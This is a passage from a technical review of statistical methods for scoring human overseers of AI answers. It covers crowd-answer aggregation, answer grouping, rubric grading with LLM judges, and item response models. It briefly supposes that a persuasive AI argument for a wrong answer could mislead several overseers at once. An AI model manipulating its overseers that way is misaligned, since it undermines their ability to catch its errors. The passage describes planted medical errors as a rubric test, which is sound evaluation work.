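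Below the threshold, collecting more answers makes the results worse. In simulations of hard questions with a low θ, the program's confidence in the common wrong answer rose as answers came in, because it could not tell a hard question with one popular mistake from an easy question. Lin and colleagues left this ambiguity for future work and noted that real workers generally did not behave this way. Overseers might, if several of them read the same persuasive AI argument for a wrong answer, which could lower their accuracy and lead them to make the same mistake.

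#### The test on school mathematics

The program, LazySusan, decides after each answer whether to pay for another or submit the most likely answer so far. Lin and colleagues tested it with Amazon Mechanical Turk workers on 134 math questions about as hard as those on the SAT, the American college entrance test. They set the penalty for a wrong conclusion at 100 times the price of one worker's answer. They compared the program with a majority vote of up to seven workers.

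LazySusan answered 99.25% of the questions correctly using 5.17 answers per question, while the majority vote answered 95.52% correctly using 5.46. LazySusan got one question wrong and the majority vote got six, which gives the 83.2% reduction in error that the paper reports. The paper also reports a highly significant result for net utility, which combines errors and costs. For accuracy alone, a sign test on a difference of five questions gives a p-value of 0.06 at best.

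In one question, workers had to find the largest odd factor of 860, which is 215. Four of the first seven workers wrote 43, the largest prime factor, so the majority vote chose 43. LazySusan had estimated from earlier questions that the first three workers to write 43 were relatively inaccurate, and it requested more answers. After 14 answers, it had six for 215 and five for 43, and it submitted 215. LazySusan did better here because it used estimates of the workers' accuracy and bought more answers, which cost twice as much as the vote.

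In a second experiment, workers estimated the areas of 200 triangles drawn on a grid, and each triangle received five answers. Many answers were off by one, so mistakes often coincided. A version of the model that estimated skill, difficulty and θ together was right on 65.5% of the triangles, compared with 54.1% for majority voting.

Both experiments tested whether the inferred answers were right. But scoring overseers requires the estimated γ to match each worker's real error rate, and neither experiment reports comparing the two. The mathematics task also avoided the problem of equivalent answers written in different ways, because the instructions told workers to type 5 and not 5.0 or 10/2.

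### Distances instead of matches

Two good translations of a sentence are seldom identical, so we learn almost nothing about translators by counting exact matches. In *Modeling and Aggregation of Complex Annotations via Annotation Distances*, Braylan and Lease (2020) proposed using the distances between answers instead. Whoever sets the task supplies a distance function, and the statistical model uses only the resulting distances. They applied this method to translations, rankings, labelled stretches of text and diagrams of sentence structure.

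Braylan, Marabella and colleagues (2023), in *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations*, extended the approach to objects marked in images, among other tasks, and gave an example with three English translations of an Urdu sentence. The distance is one minus GLEU, a measure of shared word sequences:

| Translator | Distance to the other two | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.433 and 0.859 | 0.646 |
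| 2 | 0.433 and 0.876 | 0.655 |
| 4 | 0.859 and 0.876 | 0.867 |

Translators 1 and 2 both wrote that Hamas and Israel should make peace so that the bloodshed ends. Translator 4 wrote a garbled sentence that stops at "the blood and evil". The simplest method picks the answer with the smallest average distance to the others, which generalises majority voting. A translator's average distance over all the sentences is a crude score for that translator.

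The main model, multidimensional annotation scaling, combines the two. It places every answer to an item as a point x in a space of a few dimensions, with the truth at the origin. The distance between raters u and v on item i is then roughly the distance between their points:

D(u, v) ~ Normal(‖xᵤ − xᵥ‖, σ).

Each point comes from a normal distribution centred on the origin, whose spread depends on γᵤ·δᵢ, where γᵤ is the rater's error and δᵢ the item's difficulty. The distances determine only the points' positions relative to one another. Small coordinates are more probable under this distribution, so the most probable arrangement puts a tight cluster of answers near the origin and outlying answers far from it. Raters whose answers are often near the origin get a low γ, which pulls their other answers inwards as well.

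Braylan and colleagues tested how good the chosen answers were on three sets of translations, scored by GLEU against a trusted translation, and on marked passages in medical abstracts, scored by overlap with trusted markings:

| Method | Translations J1 | Translations T1 | Translations T2 | Medical passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random rater's answer | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.57 |
| Smallest average distance | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.65 |
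| Scaling model | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.69 |
| Scaling model, 10% of items with known answers | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.69 |
| Li's translation model | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.28 | – |
| Best answer that any rater gave | 0.49 | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.82 |

Every method beats taking one rater's answer, but estimating raters' reliability improves little on simple averaging for the translations, and it makes the results worse on J1.

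The simulations are more informative for scoring overseers because every rater's true error is known. With fewer than five raters per item, the correlation between true and estimated error ranged from −0.14 to 0.66, depending on the task and the mix of raters. With five or more, it ranged from 0.48 to 0.94. A panel of one overseer and two experts has only three raters, so it falls in the unreliable range.

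A high proportion of poor raters distorted the model's results even when the number of possible answers was unlimited, although Braylan and colleagues had thought that such raters might scatter harmlessly across a large space of answers. In one simulation with mostly poor raters, the model ranked the raters who erred most as the most reliable. Measuring each rater on a few items with known answers corrected the ranking.

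#### The choice of distance

Much seems to depend on the distance function. Li's model is similar to the scaling model, except that its distances use both the words and a language model's representation of the sentences. It scored 0.28 on T2, compared with 0.24 for the scaling model with GLEU. Braylan and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the distances.

Shared wording would be a poor measure of whether an overseer's criticism of a proof is accurate. "The proof fails at step four" and "the proof fails at step six" are nearly identical by GLEU, while two accurate descriptions of the same gap may share almost no words. Overseers who write in the panel's usual style would look accurate even when their criticisms were wrong.

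Braylan, Alonso and Lease (2022), in *Measuring Annotator Agreement Generally across Complex Structured, Multi-object, and Free-text Annotation Tasks*, point out that a poor distance function adds noise and makes raters seem to agree less than they do. They propose choosing a function by how well it separates answers to the same item from answers to different items, which requires no trusted answers. But this method could favour a function that detects the topic of an answer and misses a "not", since answers to the same item share a topic whether or not they are right.

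γ measures how far a rater's answers tend to lie from the inferred centre, in the distance function's units, so it is not an accuracy even when the distance function is good. It can rank overseers, but to get an error rate from it, somebody would have to decide how far from the centre an answer must be to count as wrong.

### Groups that depend on the order of comparison

The alternative is to keep the formulas for exact agreement and use a matcher to decide which answers are equivalent. Sorting answers into groups then requires equivalence to be transitive, meaning that if A matches B and B matches C, A must match C. A matcher's judgments may not be transitive. With a tolerance of 5%, for example, 1.00 matches 1.04 and 1.04 matches 1.08, but 1.00 does not match 1.08.

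Grouping rules handle this differently. One common rule compares each new answer with a single representative of each existing group. If 1.00 arrives first, then 1.04 joins it and 1.08 starts a new group. If 1.04 arrives first, all three end up together. Another rule, used in *HEDGE* (2025), merges any answers connected by a chain of matches, so the three always form one group. Answers of 1.12, 1.16 and so on would join the same group, as long as each step is small enough to count as a match.

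Verbal answers produce such chains too. "A beta blocker" might pass as the same recommendation as either "metoprolol" or "bisoprolol", but metoprolol and bisoprolol are different drugs. *Calibrated?* (2026), a study of medical answers, told a language model to group answers that recommend the same drug or drug class and to separate those that recommend different drugs. These instructions conflict for metoprolol and bisoprolol, which are different drugs in the same class. The study acknowledges that several groupings may be valid, depending on phrasing and level of abstraction.

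#### Measurements from semantic entropy

Much of the evidence on grouping answers comes from research on when to trust a language model. In *Semantic Uncertainty*, Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) sampled ten answers to each question from one model and grouped them by meaning. Two answers went in the same group if a smaller model judged that each implied the other. Semantic entropy measures how widely the answers spread over the groups, and a wide spread suggests that the model may be wrong.

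On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, ten answers sampled from one model fell into 1.89 groups on average when the model's main answer was right and 3.89 when it was wrong. On CoQA, where the answer is in a supplied text, the averages were 1.27 and 1.77. The answers varied more when the main answer was wrong, as the argument from agreement requires. But samples from one model are not independent, and a model with a fixed misconception will repeat it. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) therefore limit the method in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* to arbitrary errors, which they call confabulations.

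Kuhn and colleagues admit that their equivalence judgments are not strictly transitive and that the groups may depend on the order of comparison. They noticed no problem when they inspected the results, but they give no rate. The judgments agreed with hand labels 92.7% of the time on TriviaQA and 95.3% on CoQA. When they raised the sampling temperature until many answers were nonsense, agreement fell to 61%.

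Other figures vary with the material:

- McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, compared automatic groupings with one person's on short answers to questions that each have several right answers. Where that person found more than one group, the two methods based on mutual implication agreed with the person about 84% and 85% of pairs.
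- *Auditing Pairwise Equivalence Judgments* (2026) had language models compare research hypotheses written by AI agents. Reversing the order of the two hypotheses changed 5 of 180 decisions, and three judge models agreed with one another on 96% to 98% of pairs. These are measures of consistency, and the judges could share a mistaken idea of equivalence.
- *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) measured transitivity directly, though for judgments of quality instead of equivalence. Violations were rare overall, at 0.8% to 4.1%, yet between 33% and 67% of documents had at least one.

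The last result matters for grouping because one bad judgment can affect many pairs. If six raters give one answer and four give another, there are 24 pairs across the two groups, and under the chain rule a single false match among them merges the groups. If each of these pairs independently has a 1% chance of a false match, the groups merge 21% of the time. All 45 pairs then count as agreeing, instead of 21. Comparing each answer with one representative avoids most of this risk, but makes the result depend on which representative is chosen.

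#### What grouping errors do to a score

Suppose three equally accurate raters never share a wrong answer, and a matcher judges each pair separately. The formula from the start of this section then gives these estimates:

| True accuracy | Matcher misses 10% of equivalences | Matcher accepts 10% of non-equivalent pairs | Both errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 38% | 49% | 48% |
| 70% | 66% | 74% | 70% |
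| 90% | 85% | 91% | 86% |

Splitting answers that belong together lowers the estimate, and merging answers that don't raises it. These errors happen to cancel for the raters at 70%, but the same matcher makes the estimates too high for weak raters and too low for strong ones.

The matcher's errors may also affect some raters more than others. Suppose all three raters are 70% accurate and the matcher always detects agreement between the two experts, but misses 20% of the cases where an expert and the overseer agree, because the overseer phrases things unusually. The formula still estimates the experts' accuracy at 70%, but it estimates the overseer's at 56% because it counts all the matcher's misses as the overseer's errors.

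### When a lone answer is right

So far each question has had one right answer. If a question has four right answers and three perfect raters each pick one at random, any two raters agree a quarter of the time, so the formula gives all three an accuracy of 50%.

Raters with different habits fare even worse. Suppose two experts give the usual right answer on 90% of questions and a rarer right answer on the rest, while an overseer gives the usual answer on only 30% and a rarer right answer on the rest. If the rarer answers never coincide, the experts agree with each other on 81% of questions and with the overseer on 27%. Their estimated accuracy is then 90%, and the overseer's is 30%, even though every answer was right.

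Questions with many right answers are easy to find. McCabe and colleagues assembled 131 of them, including one that asks for a piece by Beethoven and has 722 right answers. They caution that varied answers need not be wrong and that a model can be confidently wrong. Lin and colleagues hoped to extend their model to questions with more than one right answer, such as the phone number of an executive with two mobile phones. The version they tested can only treat a second right answer as a wrong one that several people happened to give. The scaling model has the same limitation, because it assumes a single best point and places an isolated answer far from it. Braylan and colleagues advise against aggregating answers when many different ones are equally valid.

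Clustering can recover a minority answer if enough people give it, but not an answer that only one person gives. An overseer who alone notices the real gap in a proof produces the same pattern of agreement as one who invents a gap. This is a serious defect for testing oversight protocols, since a protocol that helps people find what others miss would lower their scores. Scoring by agreement would also reward overseers for writing what they expect the experts to write.

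Items with known answers help a little, because an overseer that does well on them deserves some trust when it gives an answer to another item that no one else gave. A more direct check is to show that answer to the experts and ask whether they accept it, since people can often recognise a good point they didn't think of. Their replies are then ordinary accept-or-reject verdicts. But experts who see the overseer's reasoning may be persuaded by it even when it is wrong, and then their errors are no longer independent of the overseer's.

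## What does splitting an answer into yes-or-no criteria measure?

Matching and agreement both treat an answer as a single unit. A rubric instead lists several criteria for the answer, a judge says yes or no to each, and a rule turns these verdicts into a score or a pass. Experts who disagree about whether an answer is right may still agree about most of the criteria. Researchers can apply a rubric to an AI system's answer and use the result as a reference standard for scoring overseers' verdicts. They can also apply one to an answer that an overseer has written.

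Each of these steps can go wrong. Whoever chooses the criteria may leave out one that matters, the judge may get a verdict wrong, and the rule may hide a serious failure.

### A child's ear infection

Suppose a parent asks an AI system what to do about a child's ear infection, and a doctor writes this (invented) rubric for the answer:

1. Says that most ear infections clear up without antibiotics
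2. Recommends a medicine for pain and fever
3. Says to follow the dose for the child's age
4. Says when to see a doctor if there is no improvement
5. Names swelling behind the ear as a reason for urgent care
6. Says that a feverish baby under three months needs urgent care
7. Asks how old the child is
8. Asks about discharge from the ear
9. Warns against putting anything in the ear
10. Uses words that a parent will understand

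*When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an answer to a question like this in which a language model had deliberately changed the suggested medicine from acetaminophen or ibuprofen to aspirin. Aspirin can cause Reye's syndrome, a rare but dangerous illness, in children. Both clinicians who reviewed the change said it could affect the child's treatment.

An answer that recommends aspirin can meet all ten criteria, because criterion 2 doesn't specify which medicine. If the doctor had written criterion 2 as "recommends acetaminophen or ibuprofen", the answer would score 90%.

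### What the criteria leave out

Good rubrics take a lot of work. OpenAI produced HealthBench, a test of medical answers, with the help of 262 physicians. It contains about 5,000 conversations, each with its own rubric. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, so a rubric can penalise harmful statements as well as reward useful ones. An answer's score is the points it earns divided by the positive points available.

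*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), which tests whether AI agents can reproduce published machine learning research, is more detailed still. It breaks 20 papers down into 8,316 pass-or-fail criteria. Each rubric took several weeks to write, with help from an author of the paper. The researchers say many other rubrics would have been just as valid.

Farrow and colleagues measured what medical rubrics miss. They had one language model answer the questions in three benchmarks and another plant a single medical error in each answer, without seeing the criteria. Then they scored both versions with the benchmark's own rubric and judge:

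| Benchmark | Original scored higher | Same score | Altered version scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 31.1% | 57.7% | 11.2% |
| LiveMedBench | 16.1% | 76.6% | 7.3% |
| HealthBench Professional | 7.0% | 89.2% | 3.7% |

Twelve clinicians reviewed 117 of the HealthBench pairs, with two clinicians reviewing each pair. In 80% of the reviews, the clinician said the error could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

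The rubrics were best at catching errors that a doctor could foresee. On HealthBench, answers altered to tell a patient who needed care to wait scored lower than the originals 73% of the time. Answers with a wrong dose scored lower only 20% of the time, although every clinician who reviewed a dosage error considered it important. A doctor can anticipate that an answer should mention the emergency department, but can't list every wrong dose. Answers with a wrong dose scored higher than the originals 12% of the time, which is probably noise from the judge, since a planted error should never raise a score. Some of the 20% may be noise too.

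Longer rubrics didn't solve the problem. HealthBench questions with more criteria produced fewer ties, but the extra score differences favoured the altered answer about as often as the original. A criterion helps if it checks the fact the error changed. In a separate test on 490 pairs of correct and incorrect medical answers, Farrow and colleagues removed the criteria that checked specific facts, and the share of ties on the hardest pairs rose from 3.6% to 39%.

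Planted errors may differ from the errors that models make on their own, and nobody had checked the original answers for mistakes. The comparison still shows that a high rubric score is weak evidence that an answer contains nothing dangerous.

Bad wording causes other errors. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) distinguishes rubrics that lack a necessary criterion from those whose criteria are too rigid or combine several requirements. "Recommends acetaminophen" would be too rigid, because ibuprofen is also acceptable. "Recommends a suitable medicine and gives the dose" combines two requirements, so the judge has to guess how to score an answer that meets only one.

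### Splitting a text into claims

Software can also derive the criteria from the answer itself. FActScore (Min et al., 2023) splits a long text into short factual claims and reports the share that a trusted source supports.

This share depends on how the software splits the text. Suppose the earache answer makes five claims and only the one about aspirin is false, so the score is 80%. If the software splits one of the true claims into three, the score for the same answer rises to six out of seven, or 86%. If it instead leaves the false claim about aspirin joined to a true one, the checker may accept the whole sentence because half of it is right, which would raise the score to 100%.

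Studies have found both problems. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) reports that FActScore is sensitive to how the text is split into claims, and that only 86% of the claims produced by one method followed from the original text. It recommends discarding the rest. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports that a recurring error was accepting a compound claim on partial evidence.

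*Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) reports that in earlier studies, finer splitting did not consistently improve accuracy across texts of different lengths and checkers of different strengths. *CREDENCE* (2026) reviews work in which the best level of detail depended on the checker, and in which training the splitter to suit its checker raised a combined measure of precision and recall by up to 6.24 points. Factuality scores from different combinations of splitter and checker are therefore not directly comparable.

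Expert rubrics can miss errors that their authors didn't expect. Claim splitting misses omissions because it checks only what the answer says, so an answer consisting of one true sentence scores 100%.

Farrow and colleagues tried using claim splitting to catch errors that the rubrics miss. They took 380 HealthBench pairs with tied rubric scores, split the answers into claims and searched for evidence on each claim. This flagged about 78% of the planted errors. It also flagged at least one claim in 55% of the original answers, and nobody checked how many of those flags were justified.

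### Judging one criterion at a time

Competent judges disagree even when they use a fixed list of criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 verdicts from 186 physicians on 34 general criteria that HealthBench applies to many questions. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases.

Differences between strict and lenient physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and differences between criteria explained 15.8%. The rest depended on the particular case. Physicians mostly agreed about clearly good and clearly bad answers and split over borderline ones. Splitting an answer into criteria doesn't solve the problem of partly right answers, because an answer can also partly meet a criterion.

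Missing context or ambiguous wording more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. Clearer questions might therefore reduce disagreement, but missing context and ambiguous wording explained only about 3% of its variation.

Criteria written for a particular question are easier to judge than general ones. When Farrow and colleagues compared three language models as judges, each pair agreed on 88% to 91% of the question-specific criteria and 71% to 82% of the general ones.

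Agreement doesn't show which judge is right, so Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, constructed 210 short answers whose contents were known exactly. The answers covered 15 science questions, each with a checklist of ten elements. Each answer contained a random selection of the elements for its question. A missing element had a 65% chance of being replaced by a distractor, a sentence on the same topic that said something else.

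Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, judged every element. It returned usable verdicts for 180 answers, and 4.72% of those verdicts were wrong. It accepted 10.4% of the absent elements and rejected 0.1% of the present ones, so its J for a single criterion is about 0.90. It gave one answer about refrigerators credit for an expansion valve that the answer never mentioned.

The errors were concentrated in a few questions and checklist elements. Three of the 13 questions with usable verdicts accounted for 46 of the 85 errors, and five of the 130 checklist elements accounted for 25. If those five elements were absent about as often as the others, the judge accepted them roughly four times out of five when they were missing. An average error rate of 10% therefore doesn't reliably predict the error rate on a rubric that contains such an element.

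Real rubrics are probably harder to apply than Zhu's checklist, because Zhu's answers repeated its wording exactly and the judge mainly had to find matching sentences. The error rate is also uncertain because 30 answers had no usable verdicts. Counting every verdict on those answers as an error would raise the rate to 18.3%.

### Cheap judges with a good answer key

The best argument for rubrics is that they make grading less dependent on the grader. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Jhen-Ke Lin, 2026), two inexpensive models, each at three levels of reasoning effort, answered 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams and graded one another's answers. The answer being graded explained 95.6% of the variation in scores, and the choice of judge explained 0.2%. Replacing the two most expensive judges with the two cheapest changed an answer's score by an average of 1.9%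 of full marks. Leading models gave similar scores.

Lin then removed parts of the rubric for twelve of the questions. When Lin removed the criteria but kept the official answer, the judges' reliability hardly changed, from 0.880 to 0.888 on a scale where 1 means the judges are interchangeable. When Lin removed the official answer too, reliability fell to 0.628 and scores rose by 7.4% of full marks.

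These results are good evidence that a small model can apply a clear standard, but most of the benefit came from having a reference answer rather than from splitting the task into criteria. No human graded the answers, so the judges might share mistakes. The only checks on accuracy were blank answer sheets, which always scored zero, and the official answers, which averaged 0.99.

Farrow and colleagues' test with 490 pairs provides better evidence for specific criteria. When the rubric was general, the results depended heavily on which model did the grading, but they depended on it less as the criteria became more specific.

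Rubrics also make some very large grading jobs affordable. Grading one PaperBench attempt can take an expert tens of hours. A model judge does it for about $66, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.83 against human verdicts. Starace and colleagues expect more reliable judges to need rubrics with less detail.

### An error-free judge with a reliability of 0.52

Researchers without trusted labels sometimes use an internal-consistency coefficient to assess a judge. For yes-or-no criteria, the usual one is KR-20, which comes from educational testing. With K criteria, it is

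KR-20 = K/(K − 1) · (1 − Σ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)/s²),

where pⱼ is the share of answers that meet criterion j and s² is the variance of the total scores. If the criteria are unrelated, the variance of the totals equals the sum of the separate variances, and the coefficient is about zero. It rises when answers that meet one criterion tend to meet the others.

Zhu calculated a KR-20 of 0.5223 from the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 from the error-free verdicts. The 0.52 can't be read as the judge's reliability, because a judge that never errs would get almost the same value.

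The error-free value depends only on the answers, not on the judge. Each element was present in about 55% of the answers, so the variances of the ten elements add up to about 2.47. The totals had a standard deviation of 2.16, so their variance was about 4.67. The formula then gives 10/9 · (1 − 2.47/4.67) ≈ 0.52.

The same judge would get a different KR-20 on a different set of answers. In Zhu's simulations, with the judge's error rate fixed at 4.72%, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 when all the answers were about equally complete to 0.68 when their completeness varied widely. A judge with twice the error rate could get the same KR-20 on a more varied set of answers.

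The judge's errors can raise or lower KR-20. Independent errors at the judge's rates would have lowered it to about 0.47. The real errors clustered within answers and questions, which pushed it back up, so the near-perfect match with 0.5231 is partly a coincidence. In an extreme case, a judge that decided all ten criteria for each answer with a single coin toss would have a perfect KR-20 of 1.

Lin found a similar problem with another reliability coefficient. It was only 0.47 on questions without a published rubric, even though the judges disagreed about as much on those as on most of the other questions. The coefficient was low because the judges gave nearly every answer the same mark.

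Zhu tested two other statistics that people might mistake for a judge's accuracy. With a pass mark of five elements, the judge made the right pass-or-fail decision for 93% of answers. The dependability index was 0.60 for the judge's verdicts and 0.54 for the error-free verdicts. Livingston–Lewis accuracy was 0.81 and 0.78, respectively.

Livingston–Lewis accuracy is still useful. It treats the ten criteria as a sample from a larger set and estimates how often the pass-or-fail decision would agree with one based on the whole set. With error-free verdicts, the estimated disagreement was 22%, about three times the judge's error rate of 7%, so on these artificial answers the choice of criteria mattered more than the judge's mistakes.

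### Requiring every criterion

The strictest way to combine verdicts is to pass an answer only if it meets every criterion. The judge's error rates then multiply. With Zhu's judge and ten criteria, a perfect answer passes with probability

0.999¹⁰ ≈ 0.99,

and an answer missing one element passes with probability

0.104 · 0.999⁹ ≈ 0.10.

These figures assume independent errors. If the judge's errors always coincided, so that a judge who overlooked one missing element overlooked them all, the results for badly incomplete answers would be much worse:

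| Elements missing | Passes if errors are independent | Passes if errors coincide |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 99.9% |
| One | 10% | 10% |
| Two | 1% | 10% |
| Three | 0.1% | 10% |

Given the correlation Zhu reports between errors, the actual figure for two missing elements is roughly 2%, which is twice what it would be if the errors were independent but well below the maximum.

The rule works this well only because the judge almost never rejects an element that is present. If the two error rates were swapped, a perfect answer would pass only a third of the time. Physicians are closer to the swapped case. In Borgohain and Mariathas's data, when one physician says an answer meets a criterion, another disagrees about one time in seven. If that held independently for each of ten criteria, an answer that one physician considered perfect would pass a second physician only about one time in five.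 Criteria written for a particular question would probably do better.

Even a tiny error rate matters when a rubric is very long. PaperBench has an average of 416 criteria per paper. A judge that wrongly rejected just 0.1% of them would fail a perfect replication about a third of the time.

### Does a longer checklist make a better standard?

Medical researchers use a similar rule when no single test is good enough. A composite reference standard might count patients as ill if any of several tests is positive. Schiller, van Smeden and colleagues (2015), in *Bias due to composite reference standards in diagnostic accuracy studies*, showed that adding tests catches more ill patients but also mislabels more healthy ones, unless every test has perfect specificity. Dendukuri and colleagues (2018) warn in *Concerns about composite reference standards in diagnostic research* that more tests can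 therefore make the standard less accurate, and that a new test's estimated accuracy against it varies with how common the disease is.

Requiring an answer to meet every criterion applies the same rule to flaws, since an answer counts as flawed if it fails any criterion. But unlike the medical tests in a composite, which all check for one disease, each criterion checks for something different, so a new one may detect a flaw that no other could.

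To see whether the warning carries over, take answers that currently pass and are right in every respect that the rubric covers. Let d be the share with a flaw that only a new criterion would catch, f the judge's probability of accepting an absent element and r its probability of rejecting a present one. The new criterion correctly fails a share d(1 − f) of these answers and wrongly fails a share (1 − d)r. It makes the verdicts more accurate if

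d/(1 − d) > r/(1 − f).

With Zhu's judge, a new criterion is worth adding if more than about one in 900 such answers has the flaw. If the judge rejected 10% of the elements that were present, more than 10% of the answers would need to have the flaw. The warning applies to judges that often reject criteria an answer meets, but hardly applies to a lenient judge like Zhu's.

The problem with prevalence remains even with a lenient judge. If half the answers are perfect and the rest are missing one element, an overseer that never makes a mistake has an apparent sensitivity of 91% when scored against Zhu's judge. If only one answer in ten is perfect, its apparent sensitivity drops to 52%, because nearly half the answers the judge passes are incomplete. Zhu's own data have a similar problem. The judge gave nine answers full marks, but only six of the 180 deserved them.

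Schiller and colleagues show that shared mistakes can reverse the bias here too, which is a risk if the overseer and the judge are based on the same language model.

### Adding up points

Most rubrics add up points instead of requiring every criterion to be met. The judge's errors then affect the result less. In Zhu's experiment, the judge's totals were too high by an average of only 0.46 out of ten.

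A sum also distinguishes between systems that rarely produce a perfect answer. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) tested AI agents on software tasks written by experts. Four of the models earned full credit on 1.0% to 3.8% of their attempts, which made them hard to tell apart. With partial credit, their average scores ranged from 32.2% to 40.0%, and one model was clearly ahead.

But a sum lets minor successes make up for a disqualifying error. The guide to rubric quality suggests checking how much of the score is left when an answer fails one essential requirement but meets all the others. The earache answer with aspirin keeps 90%, even with a rubric that names the right medicines. A harmless answer that neither asks about discharge nor warns against putting things in the ear scores only 80%.

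Several benchmarks try to prevent this by marking some criteria as critical. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* caps the score if an answer fails one of these, for example at 60%. Mind2Web 2, a test of AI agents that search the web, gives no credit if any critical criterion fails and otherwise averages the non-critical ones. The table applies these rules to the earache answers, with the choice of medicine as the only critical criterion:

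| Rule | Complete answer | Recommends aspirin | Two minor omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add up points | 100% | 90% | 80% |
| Require every criterion | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Cap at 60% if a critical criterion fails | 100% | 60% | 80% |
| Zero if a critical criterion fails, otherwise average the rest | 100% | 0% | 78% |

*PPT-Eval* (2026), a test of agents that edit presentations, softens Mind2Web 2's rule so that partial progress on critical criteria still earns credit. It caps the penalty for non-critical failures at 0.3.

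All these rules work only if someone foresaw the fatal error. The original rubric asks only for "a medicine", so the answer with aspirin gets full marks under every rule.

### Criteria that fail together

One could also treat the criteria as raters in a latent class model and use it to estimate which answers are good. This assumes the criteria are conditionally independent (local independence), which rubrics often violate. An answer that recommends no medicine for an earache will probably not mention a dose either. In PaperBench, an agent can't run code that it hasn't written, or match results without running the code. Starace and colleagues note that the order of their criteria reflects such dependencies but doesn't specify them, and suggest recording them explicitly.

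The effect can be large. Suppose half the answers are good, and each of three criteria is met by 70% of good answers and 30% of poor ones, giving each a J of 0.40. Two of the criteria concern medicine and the third concerns urgent symptoms. If the two medicine criteria correlate at 0.5 within each group of answers, the closed-form solution for three raters gives them each a J of 0.76 and the third criterion a J of 0.21. The model has mostly sorted the answers by how they deal with medicine, so the only criterion about urgent symptoms appears to have little value.

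Some of the dependence between criteria arises because better answers meet more of them. Item response models, which place each answer on a continuous scale of quality, can account for that part, but not for the extra dependence between two criteria about the same medicine.

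## When does a continuous scale of quality serve better than right and wrong?

Item response models come from educational testing, where examiners infer a student's ability from the exam questions the student gets right. In oversight, the quality of an AI system's answer replaces the student's ability, and raters or rubric criteria replace the exam questions. Item response models are latent trait models, which treat the hidden truth about an answer as a position on a scale instead of a class.

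A continuous scale suits answers that can be partly right, and raters who agree about which answers are better but not about how good an answer must be to count as right. It is much less suitable when a single error can ruin an answer.

### Thresholds and sharpness

Write θ for an answer's unobserved quality. The two-parameter logistic model gives the probability that a rater accepts the answer as

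P(accept) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

The threshold b is the quality at which the rater accepts half the time. The sharpness a, which test theorists call discrimination, determines how steeply acceptance rises around b. A rater with a very high a accepts almost everything above the threshold and rejects almost everything below it, while a rater with an a of zero is guessing. As in the latent class model, verdicts are independent once θ is known.

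A criterion can have a threshold and a sharpness too. Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, had a language model check search results against five criteria of increasing strictness and fitted this model to its replies. The last column of the table follows from the formula:

| Criterion for a document | Threshold | Sharpness | Chance of a yes at θ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
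| Is on the right topic | −2.57 | 1.17 | 95% |
| Contains useful information | −2.00 | 1.05 | 89% |
| Discusses the particular detail asked about | −0.25 | 0.94 | 56% |
| Answers the question directly | 0.71 | 1.16 | 30% |
| Treats the topic in depth | 4.12 | 0.69 | 6% |

These criteria run in order from lower to higher, which suits a single scale best. Replies to pairs of criteria had an average correlation of 0.60, which fell to 0.12 after controlling for quality. When the researchers used the scale to make a language model's rankings comparable between searches, the correlation between a search's average score and the average grade from human annotators rose from 0.538 to 0.795.

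When raters give grades instead of verdicts, the graded response model adds a threshold for each step up:

P(grade k or higher) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − bₖ))).

Subtracting neighbouring values gives the probability of each grade. For a rater with a sharpness of 2 and thresholds at −1 and 1, an answer with θ = 0 has a 12% chance of being graded "wrong", 76% "partly right" and 12% "right".

Raters can put their thresholds in very different places. Fanshawe, Lynch and colleagues (2008), in *Assessing Agreement between Multiple Raters with Missing Rating Information*, fitted a similar model to 24,177 grades that 732 pathologists had given to 52 breast tumours. One pathologist's range for grade 2 ran from 0.8 to 5.1 on the severity scale, and another's ran from −5.0 to 0.4. A tumour at 0.6, which 78% of pathologists put in grade 2, falls in the first pathologist's range for grade 1 and the second's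 range for grade 3.

The pathologists had also graded different sets of tumours, and a simple agreement score was higher for those who happened to get easy ones. The trait model corrects for this because it gives each tumour its own severity. Oversight experiments need the same correction when overseers judge different answers.

### Fitting severities by hand

The many-facet Rasch model separates the strictness of the rater from the difficulty of the criterion. In the notation used here, it is

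ln[P(grade k) / P(grade k − 1)] = θ − (criterion difficulty) − (rater severity) − (step k).

If overseers simply accept or reject whole answers, this reduces to

ln[P(accept) / P(reject)] = θ − s,

where s is the overseer's severity. Suppose three overseers judge the same 200 answers, with these invented results:

| Overseer 1 | Overseer 2 | Overseer 3 | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| accept | accept | accept | 63 |
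| accept | accept | reject | 24 |
| accept | reject | accept | 12 |
| accept | reject | reject | 20 |
| reject | accept | accept | 6 |
| reject | accept | reject | 10 |
| reject | reject | accept | 5 |
| reject | reject | reject | 60 |

Take the answers on which overseers 1 and 2 disagree. For an answer of quality θ, the probability that only overseer 1 accepts, divided by the probability that only overseer 2 does, is

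e^(θ − s₁) / e^(θ − s₂) = e^(s₂ − s₁).

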